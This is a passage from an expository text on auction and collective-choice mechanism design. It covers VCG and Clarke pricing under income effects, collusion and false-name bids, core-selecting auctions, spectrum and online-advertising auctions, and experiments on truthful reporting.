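2. Suppose two agents have positive weight. For simplicity, let the weights be equal and the constants zero, and let any other agents be indifferent. Agent 1 has the utilities 10 − z, 6 − 2z and −z.
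3. If agent 2's values are 0, 4.5 and 0, agent 1's prices are 4.5, 0 and 4.5. She gets 6 from the garden and 5.5 from the shed, so the mechanism must choose the garden. Agent 2 must be content with that, so the garden can cost her at most 4.5 more than the shed.
4. If agent 2's values are 0, 5.5 and 7.5, agent 1's prices are 7.5, 2 and 0. She gets 2.5 from the shed and 2 from the garden, so the mechanism must choose the shed. Now the garden must cost agent 2 at least 5.5 more than the shed.
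5. Agent 1's report is the same in both cases, so agent 2's prices must be the same too. They can't satisfy both requirements, so only one agent can have positive weight.
6. That agent is a fixed-price dictator when all reports are parallel. Now let the other agents' reports become non-parallel, one at a time. If this changed the dictator's prices, she could come to want a different alternative while another agent's list still offered only the old one.

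If the mechanism must also be Pareto efficient, an even smaller departure from parallel utilities leaves only dictatorships. Pareto efficiency means that no other alternative and payments could make someone better off without hurting anybody or reducing the money collected. Ma and colleagues show that one agent with one possible non-parallel utility is enough, and that the dictator pays nothing.

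### Two slopes

The theorem assumes individual rationality and no subsidy, and a group might be willing to give up either. Ma and colleagues show that this doesn't help for a slightly larger set of utilities. Suppose each agent's utility for each alternative is her value minus either α or β times her payment, where the slopes α and β are different positive numbers. Her values can be any numbers, and any combination of slopes across the alternatives is possible. With at least three alternatives, every truthful, deterministic mechanism that can choose each of them is a fixed-price dictatorship, even if it may pay agents or leave them worse off than they would be with their worst alternative and no payment. This holds even if the slopes are 1 and 1.001 and the designer knows both numbers.

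A designer can raise every price by the same amount without changing the choices of quasi-linear agents, but this can change the choice of an agent whose utility falls faster with payment for one object than for another. For example, an agent whose utility at price z is 10 − 2z for the shed and 6 − z for the garden prefers the shed at prices of 1 and 0, but the garden at prices of 6 and 5.

This leads to a contradiction if two agents have positive weight. Suppose agent 2 changes only her report for the parking space, so her margin between the shed and the garden stays the same. If this raised agent 1's whole list, it could switch the choice from the shed to the garden. That switch is consistent with truthfulness only if agent 2 is exactly indifferent between the two at her prices, and a tiny change in agent 1's values removes the indifference. So agent 1's price for the shed can't depend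 on agent 2's report for the parking space.

By the same argument, that price can't depend on agent 2's report for the garden, so it can't depend on her report at all. Neither can agent 1's price for the garden. But if both agents have positive weight, the difference between the two prices has to vary with agent 2's margin.

The result concerns exact truthfulness. When differences in slope are small, so that an agent's utility is close to parallel, she gains little from lying under the Clarke rule on willingness to pay. Against the first rival, agent 1 got the shed for 5 when she would rather have had the garden for free. The rule gave her the shed because the price gap of 5 was below her reported difference of 7, although she would actually have paid only 4 extra for it. Her loss from honesty, in money, was 5 − 4 = 1. With a different rival, it could have approached 7 − 4 = 3 but never exceeded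 it.

In general, too, an agent's gain from lying, measured in money, is at most the largest amount by which her true extra payment differs from the difference she reports. For the agent with 100 units of money, this gain is at most 2. Ma and colleagues expect most realistic utilities to go beyond the parallel domain, and they suggest that future work seek guarantees weaker than full truthfulness.

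### What escapes the theorem

If the designer knows that at least two agents have parallel utilities, she can give positive weight only to them. The rule is then a weighted VCG rule among those agents, and the others accept the result without paying. This avoids a dictatorship, but it excludes the other agents from the decision because of the shape of their preferences.

A compulsory charge can help if willingness to pay depends on the current payment only when that payment is low. Suppose the first unit agent 1 pays for the garden lowers her utility by 2, while each later unit, and every unit she pays under the other two projects, lowers it by 1. If she pays z, her utility from the garden is 6 − 2z for z up to 1 and 5 − z beyond that, and her utilities from the other two projects are 10 − z and −z. If the mechanism charges every agent 1 regardless of the outcome and adds Clarke prices, she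 never pays less than 1 and can safely report 10, 5 and 0. The charge violates individual rationality, because an agent who gets her worst project still pays 1. If the dependence occurs at other payment levels, a fixed payment to every agent can serve the same purpose, but the mechanism then violates the no-subsidy condition instead.

With only two alternatives, every utility that falls continuously with the payment is parallel. One of the two is free on an agent's list, so she never has to choose between two positive prices. She only has to compare the other's price with her willingness to pay for it. *Domain expansion of the pivotal mechanism* (Hashimoto and Saitoh, 2010) extends the Clarke rule for public goods beyond quasi-linear utility. Its mechanism is the only one that is truthful, meets a partial efficiency condition and guarantees each agent a minimum level of welfare. *Efficiency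 and strategy-proofness in object allocation problems with payments* (Shinozaki, 2023) describes that paper's setting as a choice between two public projects.

A group with three projects could use this by drawing two at random before anyone reports and then applying the Clarke rule to that pair. Whichever pair is drawn, each agent does best by reporting honestly, and nobody is a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply because the mechanism isn't deterministic. However, the draw omits the best project one time in three. With the original quasi-linear owners, the three possible pairs would produce totals of 12, 12 and 11, an average of 11.67 instead of 12.

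### One item, or one item each

Auctions allow more than collective choices do because a bidder usually doesn't care what the others receive, so bidders can want different things at the same time. Ma and colleagues credit Kazumura and colleagues with a version of the taxation principle for private utilities that aren't quasi-linear, and with applications outside collective choice, such as the sale of one item.

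The second-price auction for a single item keeps its properties when bidders have income effects. Malik and Mishra (2020), in *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*, trace this result to a 2008 paper by Saitoh and Serizawa, who define a *generalised VCG* rule that treats each bidder's willingness to pay at zero payment as her value. A bidder compares winning at one fixed price with losing and paying nothing, so the rule needs no other information about her preferences.

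The result is efficient too. In the painting auction, bidder 1 pays 7. She is at least as well off as if she had stayed out, so she won't resell the painting for less than 7, and no loser would pay more than 7 for it.

When several different items are for sale and each bidder wants at most one, generalised VCG can fail. Suppose bidder 1's utility is 10 − z with item X, 6 − 2z with item Y and −z with neither, where z is her payment, and bidder 2 would pay 5 for X and nothing for Y. Generalised VCG gives X to bidder 1 for 5, so her utility is 5, although Y is free and would give her a utility of 6.

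Demange and Gale showed in 1985 that charging the lowest market-clearing prices remains truthful here, whatever the income effects. In the example, the price of X rises to 4, at which bidder 1 is just as happy with Y for free, so bidder 2 gets X for 4. If there is also a third bidder who would pay 2 for Y, three bidders want two items when X reaches 4. Both prices then rise together, at rates that keep bidder 1 indifferent, until they reach 5 for X and 0.5 for Y, where bidder 2 is willing to drop out. Bidder 1 gets X for 5, which leaves her with 5, the same as Y would at 0.5. This calculation uses her utility at the prices reached, which a single row of willingness to pay doesn't include.

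Morimoto and Serizawa's uniqueness result for these prices requires efficiency. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026) show in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* that fairness can replace that requirement. They assume more agents than items, and require that two agents with identical preferences end up equally well off and that every item be assigned. If agents may have any preferences with income effects, only the rule that charges the lowest clearing prices meets these two requirements and is also truthful, individually rational and free of subsidies. Any rule that meets all these conditions is therefore efficient.

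If the designer knows that preferences are quasi-linear, several other rules satisfy the same five conditions. Allowing a wider set of preferences eliminates those other rules because it makes truthfulness harder to satisfy. The rule is also no longer unique if the items are identical, or if the designer knows that all of them are normal goods, which people value more as they get richer.

Even for a single item, a truthful, efficient rule may not exist if bidders care who else wins. A telephone company, for example, may benefit if a partner wins a licence and suffer if a competitor does. The sale is then a collective choice, with one alternative for each possible winner and one for the seller keeping the item. Shinozaki finds that a truthful, efficient rule with suitable limits on payments exists if two conditions hold. At zero payments, each agent must be indifferent about which rival wins,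 and at least n − 1 agents must like a rival winning at least as much as the seller keeping the item. If all agents may have income effects, no such rule exists when either condition is relaxed.

Shinozaki also finds a case in which one agent may have income effects and care who wins, provided everyone else is quasi-linear and satisfies both of these conditions. That agent first picks her favourite option from her Clarke price list, and the others then pay according to their effect on everybody else. If she were quasi-linear too, this procedure would give the same result as the Clarke rule, because the group's choice would also be her favourite at those prices.

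### Several items each

When bidders may want more than one item, income effects usually make truthfulness and efficiency incompatible. Paying for the first item changes what a bidder would pay for the second, and her price for the first depends on rivals' demand, which also changes as they pay. Malik and Mishra cite two impossibility results. Kazumura and Serizawa (2016) show that when the items differ, no rule can be truthful, efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies. Baisa (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for identical units under slightly different conditions.

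Malik and Mishra find an exception for *dichotomous* preferences, under which a bidder distinguishes only between acceptable and unacceptable bundles. For example, a broadcaster may be equally happy with any frequency on which it can operate. Even then, a good rule exists only if the designer can rule out negative income effects, under which a bidder values the items less as she becomes richer.

Suppose two small bidders each want one of two items, and each would pay 2 + 3t for it after paying t. A large bidder would pay 3 for the pair and nothing for one item. Under generalised VCG, the small bidders win because 2 + 2 exceeds 3, and each pays 3 − 2 = 1. But each would now give up her item for 1.25, because that would leave her 0.25 richer than she started, and at that wealth the item is worth only 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 to her. The large bidder could buy both items for 2.50 and gain 0.50, so the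 outcome is not efficient.

With positive income effects, the problem goes away. Winners pay no more than their willingness to pay, so winning never leaves them worse off, and they ask at least as much to part with an item as they would have paid for it. Generalised VCG is then truthful and efficient. If the possible preferences also include all the quasi-linear dichotomous ones, it is the only rule that is truthful, efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies. But adding just one preference that isn't dichotomous, such as that of a bidder who wants at most one item and has income effects, restores the impossibility.

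Shinozaki and Serizawa (2025), in *Constrained efficiency and strategy-proofness in package assignment problems with money*, study what a seller can achieve without full efficiency. She may limit the allocations she considers, as in the maximal-in-range mechanisms of the previous section, and needs to be efficient only among those. With quasi-linear bidders, any fixed set of allocations works. With income effects, she must divide the items into packages in advance, with no more packages than bidders, and let each bidder win at most one. She then charges the lowest clearing prices for the packages. No other method is truthful, individually rational and free of subsidies, treats equal bidders equally, and always sells everything.

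This leaves the seller few possible outcomes. With five items and three bidders, there are 1,024 ways to allocate some or all of the items, and the seller can use at most six. Many governments have nevertheless sold mobile licences this way, including Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark in their third-generation auctions. A main reason for such rules was to make collusion harder, and Shinozaki and Serizawa's result gives another justification.

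### Budgets and large payments

A hard limit on what someone can pay is the most obvious departure from quasi-linear utility. Suppose agent 1 values the shed at 10, the garden at 4 and the third option at 0, but can't pay more than 5. At prices of 3, 0 and 3, she wants the shed, which gives her 7, while the garden gives her 4. At prices of 6, 3 and 0, the shed still costs 3 more than the garden, but she can't afford it, so she wants the garden.

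If she reports her true values, she gets the shed in both cases but owes 6 in the second, which she can't pay. If she lowers her reported value for the shed to 5, she gets the garden in both cases and loses a shed she could have afforded in the first.

When nobody has any money to spend, prices have no effect. *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) treats a mechanism without payments as one for players whose budgets are publicly known to be zero. The group is then left with ordinary voting, subject to the limits of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

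Borrowing has a milder effect. Malik and Mishra note that spectrum bidders often borrow at substantial interest, so the true cost rises faster than the bid. A company that pays more for its licence may also have less left to build the network that makes the licence valuable. In Britain's third-generation auction, the average winning bid was 7.41 billion euros, according to figures Shinozaki cites. Kazumura and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Bulow and others name budget constraints as one of the two main reasons spectrum auctions are complex.

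The same problem can arise with small sums if the effect of a payment depends on which alternative is chosen. Ma and colleagues give the example of people who care much more about money now than later and are choosing between projects with different payment dates. Another example is a fine for missing a meeting. Raising the fine makes people more likely to turn up, so doubling it doesn't double what it costs them.

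Before relying on the Clarke rule, the flat owners could check for these problems by asking each owner how much extra she would pay for the shed if the garden were free, and how much if the garden cost nearly as much as she was willing to pay for it. If her two answers differ by a few cents, she has little to gain from lying. If they differ by as much as agent 1's answers of 4 and 7, her best report may depend on what her rivals report.

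## Joint misreports, false identities and low revenue

When agents have quasi-linear utility, none can gain by lying alone under the Clarke rule, whatever her rivals report, but two agents can gain by lying together because each one's report helps set the other's prices.

### Two owners lie together

When the three flat owners report honestly, they build the shed. Agent 2 nets 0 and agent 3 nets 1, and both would prefer a free parking space. Suppose each adds 20 to her report for the parking space.

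| Reported | Shed | Garden | Parking space | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 49 | |
| Total without agent 2 | 12 | 4 | 26 | |
| Total without agent 3 | 10 | 11 | 23 | |

The parking space wins, and it would still win if either liar were absent, so neither pays. Agent 2's gain rises from 0 to 3 and agent 3's from 1 to 6. Agent 1 loses the 3 she would have netted, the outsider no longer receives 8 in payments, and the owners get a project worth 9 instead of 12.

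Neither agent could have gained by lying alone. Agent 2 would have paid 6 for something worth 3 to her, and agent 3 would have paid 8 for something worth 6. Each lie benefits the other liar, so each has to trust the other. If agent 2 goes back to her honest report, agent 3 owes 8. But agent 2 gets the parking space for free whether or not she goes back, so she gains nothing by doing so, and the agreement may hold without enforcement.

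Agent 1 could punish them if she knew the plan. If she reports 45 for the shed, the parking space still wins by 49 to 47 and she still pays nothing, but agent 2 now owes 21 and agent 3 owes 22. She risks reporting too much, though, because a report of 48 would get her the shed and she would owe 47 for it.

The records of such a vote show two large reports for the same project, no pivotal agent and no payments. They don't prove collusion, because honest reports from two owners who badly want a parking space would look the same. The liars could also draw less attention with smaller reports, since 11 and 12 for the parking space would be enough. An auditor can still work out the pair's combined effect. Without both of them, agent 1 would have had the shed, so they caused her a loss of 10 and paid nothing. The Clarke rule doesn't charge for this loss because it removes only one agent at a time.

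In auctions, bidders more often collude by understating what they would pay. If bidder 2 stays out of the painting auction, bidder 1 pays 5 instead of 7, and the two can share the difference. A group gains this way only if it includes the two highest bidders, because otherwise the price stays the same. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls collusion probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue, and observes that people who propose new auction designs seem to give it little attention.

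### One bidder under several names

A bidder without an accomplice may be able to use a false identity instead. Suppose she values two items together at 3, and her only rival values the pair at 4. If she bids honestly, the rival wins. If she enters as two bidders, each offering 4 for a different item, they win by 8 to 4. If either were absent, the others could get a total reported value of at most 4, which the remaining identity already gets, so both payments are zero and she gets both items for free.

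The trick can lose her money. If another bidder had offered 3.50 for one of the items, she would have paid 3.50 for a pair worth 3 to her.

Collective choices are at least as vulnerable to false identities. If agent 2 could register a fictitious fourth flat owner and report 20 for the garden under both names, the garden would win by 44 to 12 and agent 2 would pay nothing under either name.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, study this problem for online auctions, where a new identity may require only another e-mail address. In their example, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and both at 14, and a rival would pay 12 for the pair. Under her own name, she wins both and pays 12. If she enters as two bidders who each offer 7 for one item, she pays 5 under each name, or 10 in total. She saves 2 without exaggerating what either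 item is worth to her.

They call an auction *false-name-proof* if a bidder always does best by reporting honestly under a single name. They prove that no efficient auction has this property when bidders may have any valuations. With the numbers from their example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Ann and Beth each want a different item and value it at 7, and Carl would pay 12 for the pair. An efficient auction gives the items to Ann and Beth. Ann would still win with any value above 5, so a truthful auction can't charge her more than 5. The same is true of Beth.
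2. Dora values each item at 7 and both at 14, and Carl is her only rival. She could enter as Ann and Beth and pay at most 10, so the auction can't charge her more than 10 under her own name.
3. Now suppose Dora values each item at only 5.50, and both at 11. An efficient auction must give the pair to Carl. But if she claims to value each item at 7, she gets both for at most 10 and gains at least 1.

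VCG is false-name-proof if additional bidders always add less to the highest total value when more bidders are already present. Yokoo and colleagues show that this holds when all bidders have gross substitutes valuations. Bidders' reports must satisfy the condition too, because if one bidder carelessly submits a report that violates it, another may profit by using a false name.

This condition doesn't prevent collusion between real bidders. Suppose one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, another values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18, so both have gross substitutes valuations. If both are honest, each wins her favourite, pays 8 and nets 2. If each pretends to want only her favourite, each still wins it but pays nothing and nets 10.

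Some designers have given up efficiency to stop false names. The simplest method is to sell everything as a single bundle in a second-price auction, where an extra name is useless. But Carl would then win the pair, for a total value of 12, when Ann and Beth could have had a total value of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes the LDS protocol, which is false-name-proof and in simulations produced more total value than always selling one bundle.

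Yokoo later identified a broader class, called price-oriented, rationing-free protocols, which work directly with price lists. To stop false names, a bundle must never cost more under one name than its parts cost under several. Truthfulness alone doesn't require this. The Clarke prices violate the condition in the example, where the pair costs 12 under one name and 10 under two. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) gives a condition called subadditivity that identifies which allocation rules can be made false-name-proof. It plays a role similar to that of weak monotonicity for truthfulness.

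A bidder can use several identities even when bidders aren't anonymous. Day and Milgrom (2007) note in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that AT&T, T-Mobile, Sprint and other large companies have at times had contracts with, or financial interests in, several bidders in the same US spectrum auction.

### Winners who pay nothing

VCG can also raise very little money even when everyone is honest. Suppose bidder 1 offers 2 for a pair of items, and bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 for a single item. Bidders 2 and 3 win. If bidder 2 were absent, the others could get at most 2 in total, which bidder 3 already gets, so bidder 2 pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to bidder 3, so the seller earns nothing, although bidder 1 would have paid 2.

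Ausubel and Milgrom give this example in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, with two spectrum licences and bids in billions of dollars. They think the revenue problem is enough to rule out VCG for most practical uses, and they derive several other problems from the same example.

More competition can reduce revenue. If bidder 3's value x is between 0 and 2, bidder 2 pays 2 − x and bidder 3 pays nothing, so the seller's revenue falls by as much as bidder 3's bid rises. The seller would earn 2 by disqualifying bidder 3, and Day and Milgrom point out that sellers often make their final checks on bidders after seeing the bids.

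Losing bidders can also collude. If bidders 2 and 3 each value an item at only 0.5, they should lose to bidder 1. But if both bid 2, they win and pay nothing.

The rule may also discourage useful mergers. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 could merge before the auction and make the pair worth more than 4 to them. As a single company, they would pay 2 for the pair, so they would merge only if the merger added more than 2 to the pair's value.

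All these problems depend on bidder 1 wanting only the pair. If she instead valued either item at 1 and both at 2, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 1, because each would take an item that bidder 1 would otherwise get. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that when the items are substitutes for every bidder, adding a bidder never reduces revenue, and neither false names nor collusion among losing bidders is profitable. Conversely, if the possible valuations include every *additive* one, under which a bundle is worth the sum of its items, and at least one under which the items aren't substitutes, then with enough bidders each problem occurs for some combination of these valuations. VCG is least reliable when items are worth more together, which is also when package bidding is most useful.

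### Charging the winners as a group

In an earlier example, a developer would pay up to 10 for two neighbouring plots, and two families, each wanting a different plot, would pay up to 8 each. Under VCG, each family pays 2, so the seller receives 4. The seller and the developer would both be better off if the developer bought the two plots for 6. An outcome is in the *core* if no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that they and the seller would all prefer.

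A *core-selecting auction* chooses the allocation with the highest reported total, then sets payments so that the outcome is in the core. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) describes core payments as VCG prices for groups, meaning that any set of winners must together pay at least the loss it causes the other bidders. The developer loses 10 because the two families win, so they must pay at least 10 between them. Auctioneers commonly choose the lowest total that meets all these requirements. One way to divide that total is the VCG-nearest rule, which Soumalias and colleagues define as choosing the payments closest to the VCG payments. Under this rule, each family pays 5.

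This stops the false-name trick described above. The two invented bidders, who got a pair worth 3 for nothing, would now have to pay at least 4 in total. Day and Milgrom prove that, among efficient auctions, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which a bidder can never earn more by using false names than she would by bidding honestly under VCG.

The main drawback is that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. The table shows the outcomes when the first family understates its value of 8 while the second family and the developer are honest.

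| First family reports | First family pays | Second family pays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |

The first family saves half of the amount by which it underreports its value. It can't pay less than its VCG payment of 2, because it would lose the plot if it reported less than 2. Each family would like the other to pay most of the 10. If both report 4, the developer's 10 beats their combined 8, and the developer gets the plots even though the families together value them at 16.

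Erdil and Klemperer, in *A New Payment Rule for Core Selecting Package Auctions*, find that small, nearly riskless lies of this kind are often easy for bidders to spot under the payment rules in use. They propose choosing the core payments closest to a different reference point. If that point is zero, for instance, the first family pays 5 whether it reports 8 or 6, and gains only by reporting less than 5.

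No choice of core payments can remove the incentive to lie altogether. According to Prasad and colleagues, Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core‐selecting auctions*, and another pair of researchers proved that if bidders may have any valuations, a truthful core-selecting auction must use the VCG payments. No such auction exists, therefore, if those payments fall outside the core. Day and Milgrom show that the best available compromise is to choose core payments that can't be changed to make one bidder better off without hurting another. No other core-selecting auction reduces one bidder's gain from lying without increasing another's. These auctions charge the VCG payments when those payments are in the core.

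Prasad and colleagues show that outside information can help. Suppose the seller knows that each family values its plot at 5 or more. Like Krishna and Perry, she can use that lowest value as a baseline. If the first family's value were only 5, the highest total would be 5 + 8 = 13. The second family gets 8 of that, so the first family pays the remaining 5. The second family also pays 5, by the same calculation. These payments are truthful and add up to the 10 that the core requires.

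Core-selecting auctions don't fully solve the disqualification problem either. Day and Milgrom argued that revenue never falls as bids rise if the auctioneer always chooses the lowest total payment in the core. Lamy's *Core-selecting package auctions* (2010) corrected this, showing that with three or more items and unrestricted preferences, no core-selecting auction that is as favourable to bidders as possible has this property, although with two items they all do.

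The extra revenue is uncertain too, because the auctioneer sees only reported values. When bidders understate their values, payments can be in the core for the reported values but not for the true ones. Prasad and colleagues cite work by Goeree and Lien in which these payments are further from the true core than VCG payments would be, and work by Ausubel and Baranov that finds the opposite.

Ausubel and Milgrom themselves give a general argument in VCG's favour. If bidders' values are independent of each other and can vary smoothly down to zero, every auction that always allocates efficiently in equilibrium, with no payments to or from losers, raises the same revenue on average as VCG. A core-selecting auction with no such payments can therefore raise more on average only if it sometimes gives items to the wrong bidders. This weakens the case for switching to one if a government cares mainly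 about who gets the spectrum. Because the result concerns only average revenue, it is less help to an official who must explain why a particular licence sold for nothing.

### Spectrum auctions

New Zealand's government faced that difficulty when it sold spectrum rights by second-price auction. The highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second-highest, and according to Day and Milgrom, who cite a 1994 account by John McMillan, "heads rolled". The difficulty arose even though bidders did not want packages, because the public could see how much more the winners had been willing to pay.

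Several governments later chose core-selecting auctions. Britain had held two by 2009, in a format that starts with rising prices and ends with sealed bids for packages. Prasad and colleagues list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland among the other users, and put the total revenue at many billions of dollars. Regulators can use the bids to defend the winners' payments, since no group of losers offered more for what the winners got.

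The United States used a VCG payment rule in its incentive auction, which bought spectrum from broadcasters, resold it to mobile companies and finished in 2017. Some winners paid nothing for certain packages even though losers had bid competitively for them. A review by Ausubel and others, cited by Prasad and colleagues, suggests that core-selecting payments could have avoided some of these cases but would have caused practical difficulties in other stages of the auction.

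### Online advertising

Varian and Harris recall in a first-hand account that Eric Veach, the main architect of Google's generalised second-price auction, worked out a truthful alternative a few months after the auction was introduced. Varian recognised it as VCG. Google thought seriously about switching in the summer of 2002 but shelved the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids above the levels they were used to.

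Ten years later, Google reconsidered VCG for contextual ads, which appear on other websites and match the content of the page. By then, Google could also change the layout. One large, relevant ad may attract more clicks than four mediocre ones, and VCG can price such a choice because it needs only the total value of each layout. The old auction could not easily do this. Contextual ads also competed in exchanges that used second-price auctions, where honest bids are best, so with VCG advertisers could use the same bid in both places.

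Varian and Harris explain how Google can settle VCG payments click by click, so that it doesn't need to know in advance how many clicks each slot will get. In the earlier example, the bids are 10, 4 and 2 and the slots get 10 and 9 clicks. Google charges advertiser 1 the next bid, 4, for each click on her own slot, and credits her with 4 − 2 = 2 for each click on the slot below. She owes 40 − 18 = 22, which is her Clarke payment.

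The system went live in late 2012. Varian and Harris describe it as close to a pure Vickrey auction, with many special cases that made it hard to build. In 2014 they reported that it seemed to be working well, and they considered most of Ausubel and Milgrom's objections irrelevant to it. Theory supports their view in the basic model of advertising slots, where each advertiser wants at most one slot. The slots are therefore substitutes, and no one bids for a package that two smaller bidders could win for nothing.

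Varian and Harris also report that Facebook uses VCG. Koddi's *The Ad Auction*, the documentation of an advertising technology company, describes Facebook as the exception, because nearly all other auction-based advertising products use the generalised second-price rule. Koddi prefers that rule because advertisers understand it better and it generally gives consistent results.

One of Google's reasons for adopting VCG has since weakened. AdExchanger's *Who Knows A Platform Best?; Praying For A Fair Auction* (2025) describes a shift, spurred on by Google, from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers in a first-price auction can gain by bidding less than an ad slot is worth to them, so they can no longer safely use the same bid there and in a VCG auction.

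## Whether people report truthfully when they face such prices

When Google considered switching to VCG in 2002, one objection was that advertisers would find it hard to understand. Laboratory experiments suggest that this worry was reasonable. Experimenters can check whether a bid is honest because they decide what the prize is worth to each subject, tell her that value, and pay the winner her value minus the price. On a real platform, nobody else can check an advertiser's bid because only she knows what a click is worth to her.

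### Sealed bids and rising prices

Kagel, Harstad and Levin used this method in 1987 to compare the sealed second-price auction with the open auction that Vickrey designed it to imitate, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Honest bidding should give the same result in both. Li (2024) reports in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that, over 30 rounds, the price matched the second-highest value in 76% of the rising auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones. Subjects tended to overbid in the sealed auctions, and prices there were still far from the second-highest value at the end. The experiment was small, with two groups of bidders in each format.

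In 2017 Li published a larger version with 144 students in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of each format. In the rising-price format, the final price was within $2 of the second-highest value 31 percentage points more often than in the other format. Li then added a random surcharge of up to $3 to both formats, so that neither would feel familiar, and the gap was still 28 points.

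Overbidding is hard to unlearn because it usually costs nothing. If bidder 2 bids 9 for a painting she values at 7, the overbid changes her result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 9, so most rounds give her no sign of a mistake. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which changing the cost of such mistakes sharply changed bids in sealed-bid auctions but had little effect in ascending-price auctions.

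### Public projects

The Clarke rule has done no better with public goods. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) ran simple, direct tests of one version of the rule. People failed to reveal their demand to a worse degree than the researchers had expected, even after seeing earlier work on related mechanisms, and the researchers left the reason open. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) list this study and Kawagoe and Mori (2001) among several in which truth-telling was far from universal.

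One possible reason is that lies can support each other. Suppose the bidder who values the painting at 5 bids 12, and the bidders who value it at 10 and 7 both bid zero. The bidder who bid 12 wins and pays nothing. Neither of the others can gain by changing only her own bid, because she would have to pay 12 to win. These bids are a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own report, yet the painting goes to the person who values it least. In the yard, agents 2 and 3 colluded by inflating their reports for the parking space, and those reports are another such equilibrium.

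A truthful mechanism is *securely implementable* if no Nash equilibrium leads to a wrong outcome. In 2006 Cason and others compared a securely implementable mechanism with other truthful mechanisms, and subjects told the truth more often under the secure one. This is some evidence that bad equilibria matter, though the mechanisms may have differed in other ways. The finding doesn't help a designer who wants to keep VCG, because VCG can fail the condition, as the painting and yard examples both show.

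### Showing people their prices

If an agent knows that her rivals set her prices, one sentence can explain why she should be honest. Describing a mechanism as a price list might therefore lead more people to report truthfully. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, tested this idea on 200 American adults recruited online. Each subject played ten rounds of a voting game and then ten rounds of a second-price auction with five bidders. The computer picked the other votes and bids at random.

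For each game, half the subjects read an ordinary description and half read a *menu description*, which starts with what the other players' reports make available to the subject. In the auction, subjects given the ordinary version read that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Those given the menu version read that the highest bid by anyone else sets their "price to win", and that they buy at this price if their own bid is higher.

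In the voting game, three voters each choose a number from 1 to 5, and the middle vote wins. Each voter has a favourite number and earns less the further the result is from it. No money changes hands, but the rule can still be written as a price list for each voter. The other two votes and every number between them are free, and all other numbers have an infinite price. If the others vote for 2 and 4, a voter whose favourite is 5 can get 2, 3 or 4, and an honest vote gets her 4. The menu description listed the "obtainable" numbers this way and explained that the one closest to the voter's own vote would win.

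| | Ordinary description | Menu description |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 70% | 80% |
| Voters who were honest in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% |
| Bids within 10 cents of the bidder's value | 37% | 34% |
| Bidders who were honest in all ten rounds | 13% | 10% |

The menu description clearly helped the voters. Its measured benefit may be slightly too large, because eleven people gave up during the voting game's instructions with the menu description and only five did with the ordinary one. The gain came from people who understood the menu description quickly. Of the 100 voters who read it, 68 answered every practice question correctly at the first attempt, and they voted honestly 87% of the time, against 65% for the rest. Understanding the ordinary description made almost no difference to honesty.

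In the auction, the small difference is well within what chance could produce. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that the two auction descriptions may have been too alike, since one more or less swaps the two sentences of the other. There was also a worrying sign in the practice questions. Eighteen people with the menu description entered the bidder's own bid as the price she would pay, compared with eight who had the ordinary one. The menu description was supposed to prevent exactly this mistake. (Readers who look for the experiment need the 2023 version of the paper. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas later changed the title, and the retitled version leaves the experiment out.)

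A larger experiment, reported in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024), measured people's understanding separately from their behaviour. It studied deferred acceptance, a mechanism that many school systems and hospitals use to match applicants to places. Each applicant ranks the places, and ranking them in her true order is a dominant strategy. Each of the 542 participants received one of five descriptions of the mechanism, played ten rounds against three computerised players for four prizes, and answered eighteen questions about whether a false ranking could ever help.

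| What the description covered | Score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| How the matching works, ordinary version | 56% | 56% |
| How the matching works, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Only that honesty is optimal, textbook version | 62% | 53% |
| Only that honesty is optimal, menu version | 71% | 59% |

The most successful description was that the other players' rankings determine which prizes a person can get, and that the person receives whichever of these they ranked highest. It left out how the mechanism works out which prizes those are, and adding the full calculation removed most of the benefit. After the ordinary training, 76% of people worked out a result without mistakes on the first attempt, but learning the calculation taught them almost nothing about honest reporting.

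Even the best description changed understanding more than behaviour. Subjects who scored below about 75% on the questions ranked honestly only around half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. Above that score, most rates of honest ranking were between 80% and 100%. A description may need to raise people's understanding past a threshold before it affects what they do. But the experiment doesn't establish that understanding caused the honesty, since careful people may do well at both.

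### Why rising prices help

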